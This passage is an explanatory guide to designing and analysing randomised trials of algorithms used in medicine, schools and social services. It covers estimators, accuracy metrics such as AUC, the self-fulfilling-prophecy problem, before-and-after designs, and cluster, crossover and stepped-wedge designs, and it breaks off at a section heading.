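# Randomised trials of algorithms that affect people: design, analysis and the duties of researchers

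## What is being tested when an algorithm enters a randomised trial?

In a randomised trial of an algorithm, researchers assign people by chance to receive a service with or without a certain piece of software, then compare what happens to the two groups. The software may be a machine learning system, which derives its rules from past data, or a fixed rule that a programmer wrote. Hospitals use such systems to warn of organ failure, and child protection agencies use them to screen reports of abuse. Courts use them to predict whether a defendant will return for trial, health programmes to choose whom to telephone, and online platforms to rank posts.

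A trial's arms are the groups it compares. A participant is anyone whose treatment or outcome depends on the assignment, whether or not they agreed to take part. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) traces the theory behind randomised trials to the statisticians Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman in the 1920s. Researchers in farming and medicine relied on such trials long before many economists used them.

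### What a comparison of two arms measures

Suppose a program helps doctors plan when to send patients home. Each patient has two potential outcomes: the length of stay if the doctors have the program, and the length of stay if they do not. The treatment effect for that patient is the difference between the two. Nobody can observe this difference, because each patient has the stay only once, either with the program available or without it. An invented example with eight patients shows how to get around this problem. The table gives both potential outcomes in days, although a real researcher would see only one for each patient.

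| Patient | Stay without program | Stay with program | Effect | Arm drawn by lot | Stay observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | −2 | program | 8 |
| B | 6 | 5 | −1 | control | 6 |
| C | 9 | 5 | −4 | control | 9 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | program | 4 |
| E | 12 | 9 | −3 | control | 12 |
| F | 7 | 8 | +1 | program | 8 |
| G | 5 | 3 | −2 | control | 5 |
| H | 11 | 6 | −5 | program | 6 |
| Mean | 8 | 6 | −2 | | |

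The average treatment effect is −2 days. This average is the estimand, the quantity the trial is designed to estimate. It doesn't show how the effect differs between individuals, since D gains nothing and F stays longer.

Suppose first that the doctors choose when to use the program, and use it for the difficult cases, A, C, E and H. Those four would stay 7 days on average and the other four 5.5, so a program that saves two days would seem to add one and a half, because the difficult patients would have stayed longer anyway. If the four patients are instead picked at random, each of the 70 possible groups is equally likely, and a long-stay patient has the same chance of being in either arm. A single draw can still put more of the long-stay patients in one arm. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, treats such imbalances as random by definition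 and advises against testing them for significance.

In the draw shown, patients in the program arm stayed 6.5 days on average and those in the control arm 8. The difference in means, −1.5 days, is the estimator: the calculation that approximates the estimand. Another draw would have given another answer. With A, C, E and F in the program arm, the difference would have been +1. Over all 70 draws, though, the estimates average exactly −2, which is what statisticians mean by an unbiased estimator. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) sets out how little this result requires: random assignment, and no effect of one patient's assignment on another patient's outcome. (Where people do affect one another, researchers may have to assign whole wards or hospitals.)

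The standard error measures how far the estimate typically strays from one draw to the next. Researchers estimate it from the spread of outcomes within each arm:

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here n is the number of patients in an arm and s² is the variance of their stays, which is 3.67 with the program and 10 without. The standard error is 1.85 days. A rough 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors either side of −1.5, from −5.2 to 2.2 days. (With so few patients, a careful analyst would use a multiplier above two and get a wider interval.) If researchers ran many such trials and calculated an interval for each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval includes a large benefit, no effect and a moderate harm, so a trial of eight patients cannot show whether the program helps, harms or makes no difference. Halving the standard error takes about four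 times as many patients.

Neyman's exact variance subtracts a third term, which grows with the variation in the effect between patients. Researchers cannot estimate this term from any data, because nobody sees both outcomes for one patient. They therefore leave it out, as Athey and Imbens explain, and accept intervals that are, if anything, too wide. For the eight patients, the true standard error is 1.67 days, and the formula without the third term gives 1.81.

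In real trials, some doctors may not use the program. Suppose A's doctor never opens it, so that A stays 10 days instead of 8. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient in the arm that the lottery picked, and the difference shrinks from −1.5 days to −1. If A were counted as a control patient instead, on the grounds that A never had the benefit of the program, the difference would grow to −2.4 days. The program would look better despite having helped one patient fewer, because A was a long-stay patient to begin with, and moving A makes the control arm look worse and the program arm look better. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this. It also estimates what a hospital manager is likely to want to know, which is what happens to patients when doctors get the program and some of them ignore it.

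### Three roles for an algorithm

A chatbot or a ranked feed acts directly on its users, who are the trial's participants, and the difficulty is deciding what the control group should get. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), the researchers assigned people either to a single session with a chatbot or to a control arm that only filled in questionnaires. A difference in distress a week later could come from the chatbot's technique or from time spent putting the breakup into words. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of a wellbeing app, Flourish, against a waiting list, and names the lack of an active control as an important limitation. The trial measures improvement on the status quo, which is a reasonable comparison, but it doesn't show whether some other absorbing activity would have done as well.

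A trial can also include the algorithm in every arm. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), all participants were to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and the arms differed in topic (personal, non-personal or open) and medium (text, a neutral voice or an expressive one). This design can show how the effects of personal and non-personal conversation differ, but not how using ChatGPT compares with not using it. Trials of a ranked feed face a similar limit. An empty screen is a poor control, so the other arm usually has to get some other ordering, such as newest first.

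An algorithm's second role is decision support, in which it advises a human who makes the final decision. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up warning that a patient's kidneys were failing. The warning followed a fixed rule about blood levels of creatinine, a waste product, and used no machine learning. Clinicians saw the pop-up, but the participants were the 6,030 patients, whose care it might change. Patients in the control arm received usual care, while the software logged alerts that no clinician could see.

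Anaesthetists have a similar device, the Hypotension Prediction Index, which uses machine learning to predict a drop in blood pressure minutes before it happens. Under the protocol in *The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery*, staff connect the monitor to patients in both arms and cover it completely in the control arm. Both arms therefore have the same equipment but differ in what the anaesthetist can see and act on. "Usual care" still needs a description, because it varies between hospitals and during a trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends that authors describe it in detail so that readers can compare it with care in their own setting.

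The third role is to allocate something scarce. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) separates this case from the others because the algorithm then directs some other intervention. Suppose a clinic has 500 patients and staff time for 50 reminder calls. An allocation policy, the rule that decides who gets a call, affects all 500 patients, including the 450 who are not called, so all 500 are participants. The control arm is a comparable population in which staff also make 50 calls but choose the patients in the old way, perhaps by working down a list. Comparing patients who got a call with those who did not, even if the recipients were chosen at random, would test the call itself rather than the policy for choosing who gets one.

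### The treatment is the whole arrangement

A trial of an algorithm also tests what staff do in response to its output, so the treatment takes longer to describe than a drug and its dose. *Year in Review 2025*, a survey of research in cardiac anaesthesia, describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues that used the Hypotension Prediction Index during lung surgery. When the index reached 70%, staff checked for a sign that the circulation would respond to fluid, and gave fluid if they found one. If fluid was no help and the heart was pumping too little, they started dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. If the heart was pumping enough but pressure stayed low, they gave a drug that narrows the blood vessels. If staff had waited until the index reached 90%, or had no dobutamine available, the patients would have received a different treatment even though the model was the same.

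The treatment includes the model, the threshold for action, the screen on which the output appears, the users' training, their response and whatever services they can call on. CONSORT-AI, an extension of the CONSORT guideline, reflects this view. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) set it out in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. They ask authors to state the version of the algorithm, how staff obtained its input data and dealt with poor data, what expertise users needed, and how the output fed into decisions. In their example, a skin cancer detector gives a percentage, and the report should state the figure, say 80%, above which doctors cut out the lesion. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, a review of 65 trials, found that authors consistently under-report some items,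 including one as basic as the algorithm's version.

The same model can have different effects in two places. Suppose it flags 30 of every 100 patients at each of two clinics, with equal accuracy. At the first, staff follow up 80% of the flags, and one in four follow-ups prevents an emergency admission, so there are six fewer admissions per 100 patients. At the second, overworked staff follow up 20%, so at the same success rate there are only 1.5 fewer. If the second clinic refers flagged patients to a specialist whose waiting list is too long for the referral to help, the model prevents no admissions. Follow-up there could even do harm by taking nurses away from sicker patients whom the model did not flag.

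In the kidney alert trial, Wilson and colleagues ran the same alert under the same protocol in six hospitals. Overall, 21.3% of patients in the alert arm and 20.9% in the control arm got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days. The alert made no clear difference in the four teaching hospitals, but in the two non-teaching hospitals 15.6% of patients in the alert arm died, compared with 8.6% in the control arm.

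The researchers call this contrast between teaching and non-teaching hospitals hypothesis-generating and consider it premature to blame non-teaching status. That is the right reading, because the harm may be real and still have some other cause. They had planned to look for differences between hospitals before the alert went live at the sites where harm later appeared, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap in deaths that large (p = 0.003). But they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and the gap is based on 92 deaths. They also looked for a mechanism, including extra intravenous fluid and fatigue from too many alerts, and found none.

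Later evidence does not support the idea of a single "effect of kidney alerts" either. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. They found that alerts were not associated with mortality but were associated with a lower risk of the injury progressing, a difference Wilson and colleagues had not found.

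Results for the blood pressure software conflict as well. *Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction*, a literature review, gives figures from HYPE, a trial published in 2020 whose outcome combined how far and for how long pressure fell below a set level. The average was 0.10 mmHg with the software and 0.44 mmHg without it. The *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management* reports that a larger trial found no reduction in low blood pressure. The two results alone don't show whether the difference came from the patients, the treatment steps, the staff or chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sensibly advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

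### Pilots and trials of impact

Before testing whether an arrangement helps people, researchers often need a pilot to find out whether it works at all in everyday use, including whether the data arrive in time and whether staff open the program. In *CONSORT 2010 statement*, their extension of the guideline to pilot trials, Eldridge, Chan and colleagues (2016) define a pilot as a smaller version of all or part of a future trial, run to find out whether that trial can and should go ahead, and how. They want researchers to plan how they will decide whether to proceed, amend the plan or stop. They also advise against formal tests of effectiveness, because a pilot is usually too small for them.

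Wilder and Zhou see a pilot's small scale as a strength. It limits the harm if the system fails and lets the team make changes along the way that would spoil a trial of impact. The drawback is that a pilot report must limit its main claims to feasibility, the obstacles encountered and the next version of the design. Some researchers use the word "pilot" more loosely. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* criticises studies that were called pilots only because they were small or took place at a single centre.

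A pilot without a control arm can record large improvements but cannot show how much of them the algorithm caused. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a chatbot built for mental health. Some of the researchers worked for its developer, Slingshot AI. By ten weeks, depression scores had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety scores by 0.79, falls that psychologists would usually call large. Many participants would have improved without the chatbot, because people tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, but all of them used it, so nobody can tell how many. Hull and colleagues conclude that their findings support feasibility, which is the most this design can establish.

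Randomising a pilot removes the bias but does not make it any larger. In the lung surgery trial, a randomised pilot with 150 patients, Habicher and colleagues found fewer and shorter episodes of low blood pressure in the arm with the software, but no reduction in kidney injury. The trial was too small to show whether the software affects kidney injury. Only eight patients had one, five in one arm and three in the other, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 15 percentage points wide, which is compatible with a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm.

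A trial of impact must be large enough to detect a worthwhile effect, and its main outcome must be fixed beforehand. Wilder and Zhou regard this rigour as something researchers owe to the people the experiment affects. Such a trial can support a firm conclusion even when the result is disappointing. Wilson and colleagues decided in advance that a 20% relative reduction in bad outcomes would justify interrupting clinicians with a pop-up. Their confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.93 to 1.13, which rules out an average reduction of much more than 7% for that alert in those six hospitals.

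## Why not judge the system by its accuracy, or by comparing before and after?

Wilson and colleagues needed 6,030 patients to find that their kidney alert made little overall difference. It is usually easier for developers to measure how well a model predicts, or for managers to check whether outcomes improved after staff began to use it, but either method can make a harmful system look helpful.

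Developers usually report two measures of accuracy. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to have the outcome than to a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% will have the outcome. Neither measure accounts for what anyone did with the prediction.

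### Accurate predictions that help no one

A prediction, however accurate, cannot help if nobody acts differently because of it. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial of software that uses health records to flag possible dementia. The software alone did not lead to more diagnostic assessments (27.8% of patients, compared with 29% in the control arm) or more new diagnoses (10.3%, compared with 12.4%). In a third arm, which combined the software with a questionnaire for patients, 15.4% received a diagnosis.

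Even a perfectly accurate prediction may not help anyone when staff act on it. For example, a clinic might refer flagged patients to a specialist whose waiting list is too long for the referral to help.

The service may also work but do little for the people at highest risk. Suppose a clinic can make 100 reminder calls. One group of 100 patients has an 80% risk of missing an appointment, mostly because they have no transport, and a call lowers the risk to 78%. Another 100 have a 40% risk, mostly because they forget, and a call lowers it to 25%. A model that ranks patients correctly by risk sends all the calls to the first group, which prevents two missed appointments, while calling the second group would prevent 15.

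### A forecast that makes itself come true

Acting on an accurate prediction can also do harm without any loss of measured accuracy. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those likely to live longest. It selects them with a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But their tumours respond better to it, so the hospital is withholding the treatment from the patients who would benefit.

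To see what happens to the AUC, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and that radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow-growing group but keeps 20 more patients in the fast-growing group alive at six months.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | All survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: treat everyone | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.60 |
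| After: treat slow-growing only | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.70 |

Under the new policy, the AUC goes up even though twenty more patients die. The AUC is the proportion of pairs of one survivor and one patient who died that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. In 49% of these pairs (0.7 × 0.7), the survivor had the slow-growing tumour and the other patient had the fast-growing one, so the model ranked them correctly. In 42%, both had the same kind of tumour, which is a tie. The AUC is therefore 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. It is higher than before because the extra deaths are all among patients whom the model had already ranked as likely to die.

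A calibration check would show a problem here, because the model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30% did. But the usual remedy is to update the model with recent data. The updated model would correctly predict 30% survival, and the hospital would seem to have even better grounds for withholding treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result about calibration. If a model was well calibrated on past data and stays so once staff use it, then for every type of patient, either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect. This is because a change in treatment that affected outcomes would move the outcome rate away from the prediction.

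A model's accuracy can fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose it labels 100 patients high-risk and 100 low-risk, and without a preventive drug, 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would have a heart attack. Staff give the drug to the high-risk group, and the number of heart attacks in that group falls to 15. The model's AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56 because the drug works. A manager who looked only at accuracy might switch the model off.

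The meaning of a change in AUC depends on what staff did before and whom they treat now, as van Amsterdam and colleagues set out:

| Whom staff treat now | Whom they treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with good prospects | No one | Benefit | Harm |
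| Those with good prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The table applies only when the model uses a single yes-or-no characteristic and staff previously treated everyone or no one. In practice, staff usually treat some patients and not others, so a hospital could not safely use the table as a test. The table does show that a rise in AUC alone cannot establish whether a policy helps or harms patients. In the researchers' simulations, AUC rose under some harmful policies, sometimes by more than 0.1, with treatment effects of ordinary size.

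The same reasoning applies to the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system in more than half of US hospitals. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, cite a finding that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all inpatients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that such poor results could partly reflect success, since patients whom staff treat in time may never develop sepsis. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the model had flagged 80 of every 100 patients who would otherwise develop sepsis, staff would have had to prevent it in about 70 of those 80 to produce a miss rate of 67%.

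### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, the US state of Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to predict whether the student would finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied the system's predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14.

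The system ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate risk and under 70% of those labelled high risk. However, the AUC did not reflect a racial disparity in the scores. White students with a score of about 0.35 and non-White students with a score of about 0.6 had the same actual graduation rate, 80%. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached these White students first, although both groups needed help equally.

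To find out whether the labels changed anything, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. For most students, a predicted chance of graduating below about 0.755 led to a high-risk label, and a slightly higher one to a moderate-risk label. A student at 0.754 and another at 0.756 are likely to be much alike except for the label. The researchers took students within 0.01 of the cut-off and fitted a straight line on each side:

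Y = α + τH + βd + γdH

Here Y is 1 if the student graduated on time and 0 if not, H is 1 for a high-risk label and 0 for a moderate one, and d is the distance from the cut-off. The coefficient τ is the jump between the two lines at the cut-off, and it estimates the effect of the label on students there. The method assumes that without the change of label, graduation rates would have varied smoothly across the cut-off. If schools had used the same cut-off to decide who got free meals, for example, the jump would have combined the effects of the meals and the label.

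The estimated effect of labelling a student high-risk rather than moderate-risk was 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6), and that of labelling a student moderate-risk rather than low-risk was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). These results are inconclusive, so they don't show that the system failed. A gain of five points would be large, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Although the dataset was large, only 1,888 students were close enough to the cut-off to count towards the main estimate.

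Even a precise estimate would not have settled whether Wisconsin should have had the system. It would have applied only to students near the cut-off, not to those at greatest risk, and it could have overstated the benefit. If a counsellor with fixed hours gives more time to a student labelled high-risk and less to one labelled moderate-risk, the gap between them widens even though the total amount of help stays the same.

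It is also unclear what help the labels led to. About two-thirds of districts logged in to the system at least once a year, and the state advised schools to start with high-risk students. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what schools did.

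Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed individual predictions. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. They then looked at the 11% of students each model ranked as most at risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated, compared with 68% in the simpler model's group. Both rates could rise a lot, so the researchers argue that giving the same help to either group would raise the state's graduation rate by about the same amount.

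Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news outlet, that school-level prediction was a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes", and it does allow for remedies such as smaller classes. The argument depends on help working equally well in the two groups, which nobody tested. The researchers acknowledge that school-level prediction would also make struggling students in successful schools less likely to get help.

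### Before and after

The simplest way to study outcomes instead of predictions is to compare outcomes before and after a system's launch. This works only if nothing else would have changed them. Suppose a health district starts using an algorithm to choose which patients get reminder calls. Attendance at appointments has been rising by three percentage points a year because bus services have improved. The algorithm chooses badly and lowers attendance by two points. In the invented figures below, all in per cent, the system is in use from year 4.

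| Year | Attendance without the system | Attendance observed | Neighbouring district, no system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 63 | 63 | 53 |
| 3 | 66 | 66 | 56 |
| 4 | 69 | 67 | 59 |
| 5 | 72 | 70 | 62 |
| 6 | 75 | 73 | 65 |

Average attendance was 63% in the three years before the launch and 70% in the three years after. The system appears to have raised attendance by seven percentage points, but it actually lowered it by two. Comparing only years 3 and 4 is also misleading, because attendance still rises by one point.

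The chatbot pilot without a control arm had the same weakness, and so does any comparison that starts from an unusually bad year. Zah, Grbic and colleagues (2026), in *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, reviewed 84 trials of AI health tools and found that 17.9% had only one arm.

In an interrupted time series, the analyst fits a line to attendance in years 1 to 3, extends it to years 4 to 6 and compares it with observed attendance. The line predicts 69%, 72% and 75%, and observed attendance is two points lower each year, so the analyst correctly estimates a loss of two points. (A real study would need many more than three earlier points to establish the trend.) This method assumes that the trend would have continued without the system. If the new buses had already reached every village by year 3, attendance without the system might have stayed at 66%.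 With the same observed figures, the system would then have raised attendance by four points on average, but the analyst would still report a loss of two.

Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group instead:

effect = (change in the district with the system) − (change in the district without it)

Average attendance in the neighbouring district rose from 53% to 62%, so the estimate is 7 − 9 = −2 points, again correct. The two districts need not start at the same level, but they must have parallel trends, meaning that both would have changed by the same amount without the system. If the neighbour had been improving by only two points a year, its average would have risen by six points, and the estimate would have been +1. Data from before the launch can expose this problem, because the gap between the districts would already have been growing. These data cannot rule out a new cause, such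 as a clinic closing in one district in year 4.

Random assignment lets researchers rely on a known procedure instead of these assumptions about trends. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster trial the best way to test a prediction model. In such a trial, randomly chosen caregivers get access to the model, and researchers compare their patients' average outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Any new bus service would then affect both arms of the trial.

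### When a study without random assignment is the best available

Sometimes a trial is no longer possible, or would take too long to answer the question. Wisconsin's system had been running across the state for years when Perdomo and colleagues began their study. They also describe two randomised trials of similar systems, one with 73 schools over a year and one with 41 schools over two years. In the larger one, researchers found slightly less chronic absence but no effect on suspensions or low grades, and the smaller one had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to follow eighth-graders to graduation, but the Wisconsin data covered that whole period. Records of a million users may also reveal more about rare harms than a trial of a few hundred.

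A good study without random assignment makes its weakest assumption easy to find and check. Researchers should explain what determined who came under the system, what else changed at the time, and what staff did with the output. If they compare outcomes over time, they should show several periods before the launch. They should also say which people the estimate applies to, and whether it changes under other reasonable methods.

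Perdomo and colleagues do much of this. They repeated their analysis with wider and narrower bands around the cut-off and for separate groups of students, and reached the same conclusion. They also tested whether the scores helped to predict graduation after accounting for all the facts used to calculate them, as they might if the scores influenced what schools do. That test was also inconclusive.

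### How rare trials are

Often a trial would be feasible but nobody runs one. Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, searched seven databases up to October 2021 and found 41 trials. More than 50,000 articles on AI and medicine appeared over the previous decade, according to *AI in randomized clinical trials*, a summary by AIM, a research programme involved in the review. The trials were typically small, with a median of 294 participants, and 21 took place at a single site. None of the 41 met every item of the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline.

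The number has grown since. Han, Acosta and colleagues found 86 trials for their review, *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*. A newer review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, includes only 54, so these totals depend heavily on what each team searched for and chose to include.

In the review by Han and colleagues, 81% of the trials reported positive primary results, but the main outcome was most often a measure of diagnostic performance. A better diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better care. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, found the same pattern in 31 trials of AI for heart and circulatory disease. Of these, 22 showed a significant benefit, mostly on process outcomes such as how long a scan took. Image-based decision support was associated with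 26% fewer major events such as heart attacks, but the reviewers had little confidence in the evidence on any outcome.

One trial accounts for 1.55 million of the 1.69 million patients in that review. Researchers gave general practices AI-enabled stethoscopes, with training, to help them detect heart disease. New diagnoses of heart failure were 6% lower than in the control arm, with a confidence interval from 14% lower to 2% higher. This result rules out more than a very small average increase in diagnoses from supplying the devices this way. Measuring the stethoscope's accuracy could not have shown that.

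Commercial products have even less evidence to support them. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 to registered trials, and 62% of those studies were observational. Only three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life.

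These counts are probably too low, because the researchers took trial numbers from FDA summary pages, could not open all of those pages, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. But even if they missed nine out of every ten trials with patient outcomes, only about 2% of devices would have had one. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so they cannot say whether AI devices are unusual.

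This is partly because manufacturers seldom need such trials. Most AI devices reach the US market by a route that requires only "substantial equivalence" to an existing product. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that insurers may pay for an authorised device regardless of the evidence on outcomes, and that the software may be out of date by the time a trial ends. Wilder and Zhou see a related problem in academic work on AI for social good, where researchers often treat deployment as the end point and reviewers do not always demand rigorous evidence that the system helped anyone.

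## Who or what should be assigned by chance?

Researchers planning a trial must choose its unit of randomisation, which is the person, case, decision-maker, site or period of time that is randomly assigned to an arm. The choice is easy in many drug trials, because a pill that one patient swallows does not affect the next patient. The effects of software spread more easily. Clinicians remember advice from one patient to the next and discuss it with colleagues, and on an online platform, participants in the two arms may compete for the same customers.

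Wilder and Zhou suggest randomising individuals when the algorithm makes a recommendation about each one. They suggest randomising groups when it runs across a whole school or hospital and nobody can cleanly limit who is exposed to it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation based on how one participant's assignment could affect other participants.

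| Unit | What the choice protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Person (a patient, a user) | Differences between the people in each arm | Staff or other participants can carry effects from one arm to the other |
| Case (a visit, a report, a task) | Differences between workers, since each worker handles cases in both arms | What a worker learns on one case affects the next |
| Decision-maker (a clinician, a judge) | Contamination between one decision-maker's cases | Fewer independent units, and colleagues still talk |
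| Site (a clinic, a school, a city) | Contamination between colleagues, and competition within the site | Very few units, so chance differences between arms can be large |
| Time period (an hour, a week) | Competition between arms, since the whole system is in one arm at a time | Effects of one period last into the next |

Small units usually give a more precise estimate because there are more of them, but large units keep more of the spillover within one arm. Assigning cases instead of persons can cause spillover even within one person, because a patient who returns to the clinic may be assigned to a different arm the second time, and the care at the first visit can affect the outcome of the second.

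### Contamination and the price of avoiding it

Suppose some software warns clinicians when a prescription looks wrong, and using it cuts the share of patients who get a wrong prescription from 20% to 12%. Researchers randomise patients, so each clinician sees warnings for about half of their patients. After a few weeks the clinicians recognise the most common mistakes and avoid them for everyone, and the error rate among control patients falls to 16%. The researchers therefore measure a reduction of four percentage points, although a hospital that adopted the software would see a reduction of eight. Recruiting more patients would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

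Contamination can also make software look better than it is. If clinicians come to rely on the warnings and check less carefully when none appear, control patients do worse than they would have if the hospital had never installed the software.

Researchers can avoid both problems with a cluster trial, in which each clinician's patients form a cluster and are all in the same arm. The drawback is that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, because the same person treats them and they often live in the same neighbourhood. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters rather than within them. If ρ is 0, the outcomes of two patients of the same clinician are no more alike than those of patients of different clinicians. If ρ is 1, all of a clinician's patients have the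 same outcome, and a second patient from the cluster adds no information.

For a cluster of m patients whose outcomes each have variance σ², the variance of the cluster's average is

Var = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If patients were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The extra term arises because each patient's outcome is correlated with those of the other m − 1. The expression in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance.

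In a trial with 100 clinicians who see 94 patients each and a ρ of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93, so the 9,400 patients provide as much information as about 4,870 independent ones. An analyst who ignored the clustering would report a standard error too small by a factor of √1.93, or 1.39. If the software did nothing, about one such trial in six would then show a statistically significant effect, instead of the usual one in 20.

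The table shows what happens when researchers change the size or number of clusters but ρ stays at 0.01.

| Design | Patients | Design effect | Equivalent independent patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clinicians, 94 patients each | 9,400 | 1.93 | 4,870 |
| 100 clinicians, 188 patients each | 18,800 | 2.87 | 6,550 |
| 200 clinicians, 94 patients each | 18,800 | 1.93 | 9,740 |
| 10 hospitals, 940 patients each | 9,400 | 10.39 | 905 |

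Doubling the number of clinicians doubles the information, but doubling the patients per clinician adds only about a third. However long the trial lasts, 100 clinicians cannot provide more information than 10,000 independent patients would (100/ρ).

The better choice therefore depends on how much contamination there would be. If contamination removes a fraction c of the difference between the arms, a trial that randomises patients needs 1/(1 − c)² times as many of them to have the same power. In the prescription example contamination removes half the difference, so the trial would need four times as many patients, compared with 1.93 times as many for a cluster trial, and it would still underestimate the difference by half. If contamination removed only 10%, the factor would be 1.23, and researchers might reasonably accept a slight underestimate in return for a much smaller trial. The two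 designs need the same number of patients when contamination removes about 28% of the difference.

Cluster trials have another weakness if clinicians enrol patients after learning their own assignment. Clinicians with the software may enrol harder cases, and the patients in the two arms would then not be comparable, even though the clinicians were assigned at random.

### Using each unit in both arms

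In a crossover trial, each unit spends time in both arms, in random order. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the idea to experiments around 1940 in which researchers alternated the diets of dairy cows. Some cows give far more milk than others, so comparing each cow with itself removed much of the noise. Clinicians also differ from one another, so a crossover trial needs fewer of them than a trial that keeps each clinician in one arm.

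Clinicians, however, cannot unlearn what the software taught them. In the prescription example, those who begin without the software see their error rate fall from 20% to 12% when they get it. Those who begin with it see their rate rise from 12% to only 16% when it is removed, because they remember the common mistakes. The average difference is therefore six percentage points instead of eight. In a drug trial, researchers can leave a gap between the two periods so that the drug clears from the body, but a gap does less to make clinicians forget what they learned.

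A stepped-wedge trial avoids asking anyone to give the software up. All sites start without it and adopt it in random order until every site has it:

| Site | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | without | with | with | with | with |
| B | without | without | with | with | with |
| C | without | without | without | with | with |
| D | without | without | without | without | with |

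This design suits a health service that intends to install the software everywhere but can train staff at only one site at a time. But it shares a weakness with before-and-after comparisons, because the data with the software come mostly from later periods than the data without it. If the software had no effect but outcomes improved by three percentage points per period for other reasons, a simple comparison would still show a benefit of six points, because the ten cells marked "with" fall in period 4 on average and the ten marked "without" in period 2.

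Analysts deal with this by comparing sites within the same period. But in the first and last periods all the sites are in the same arm, so those periods show only how the sites differ. The comparison also mixes sites where staff have just started using the software with sites that have used it for months. If the effect grows with experience, a single average may not describe either group well.

### When participants compete

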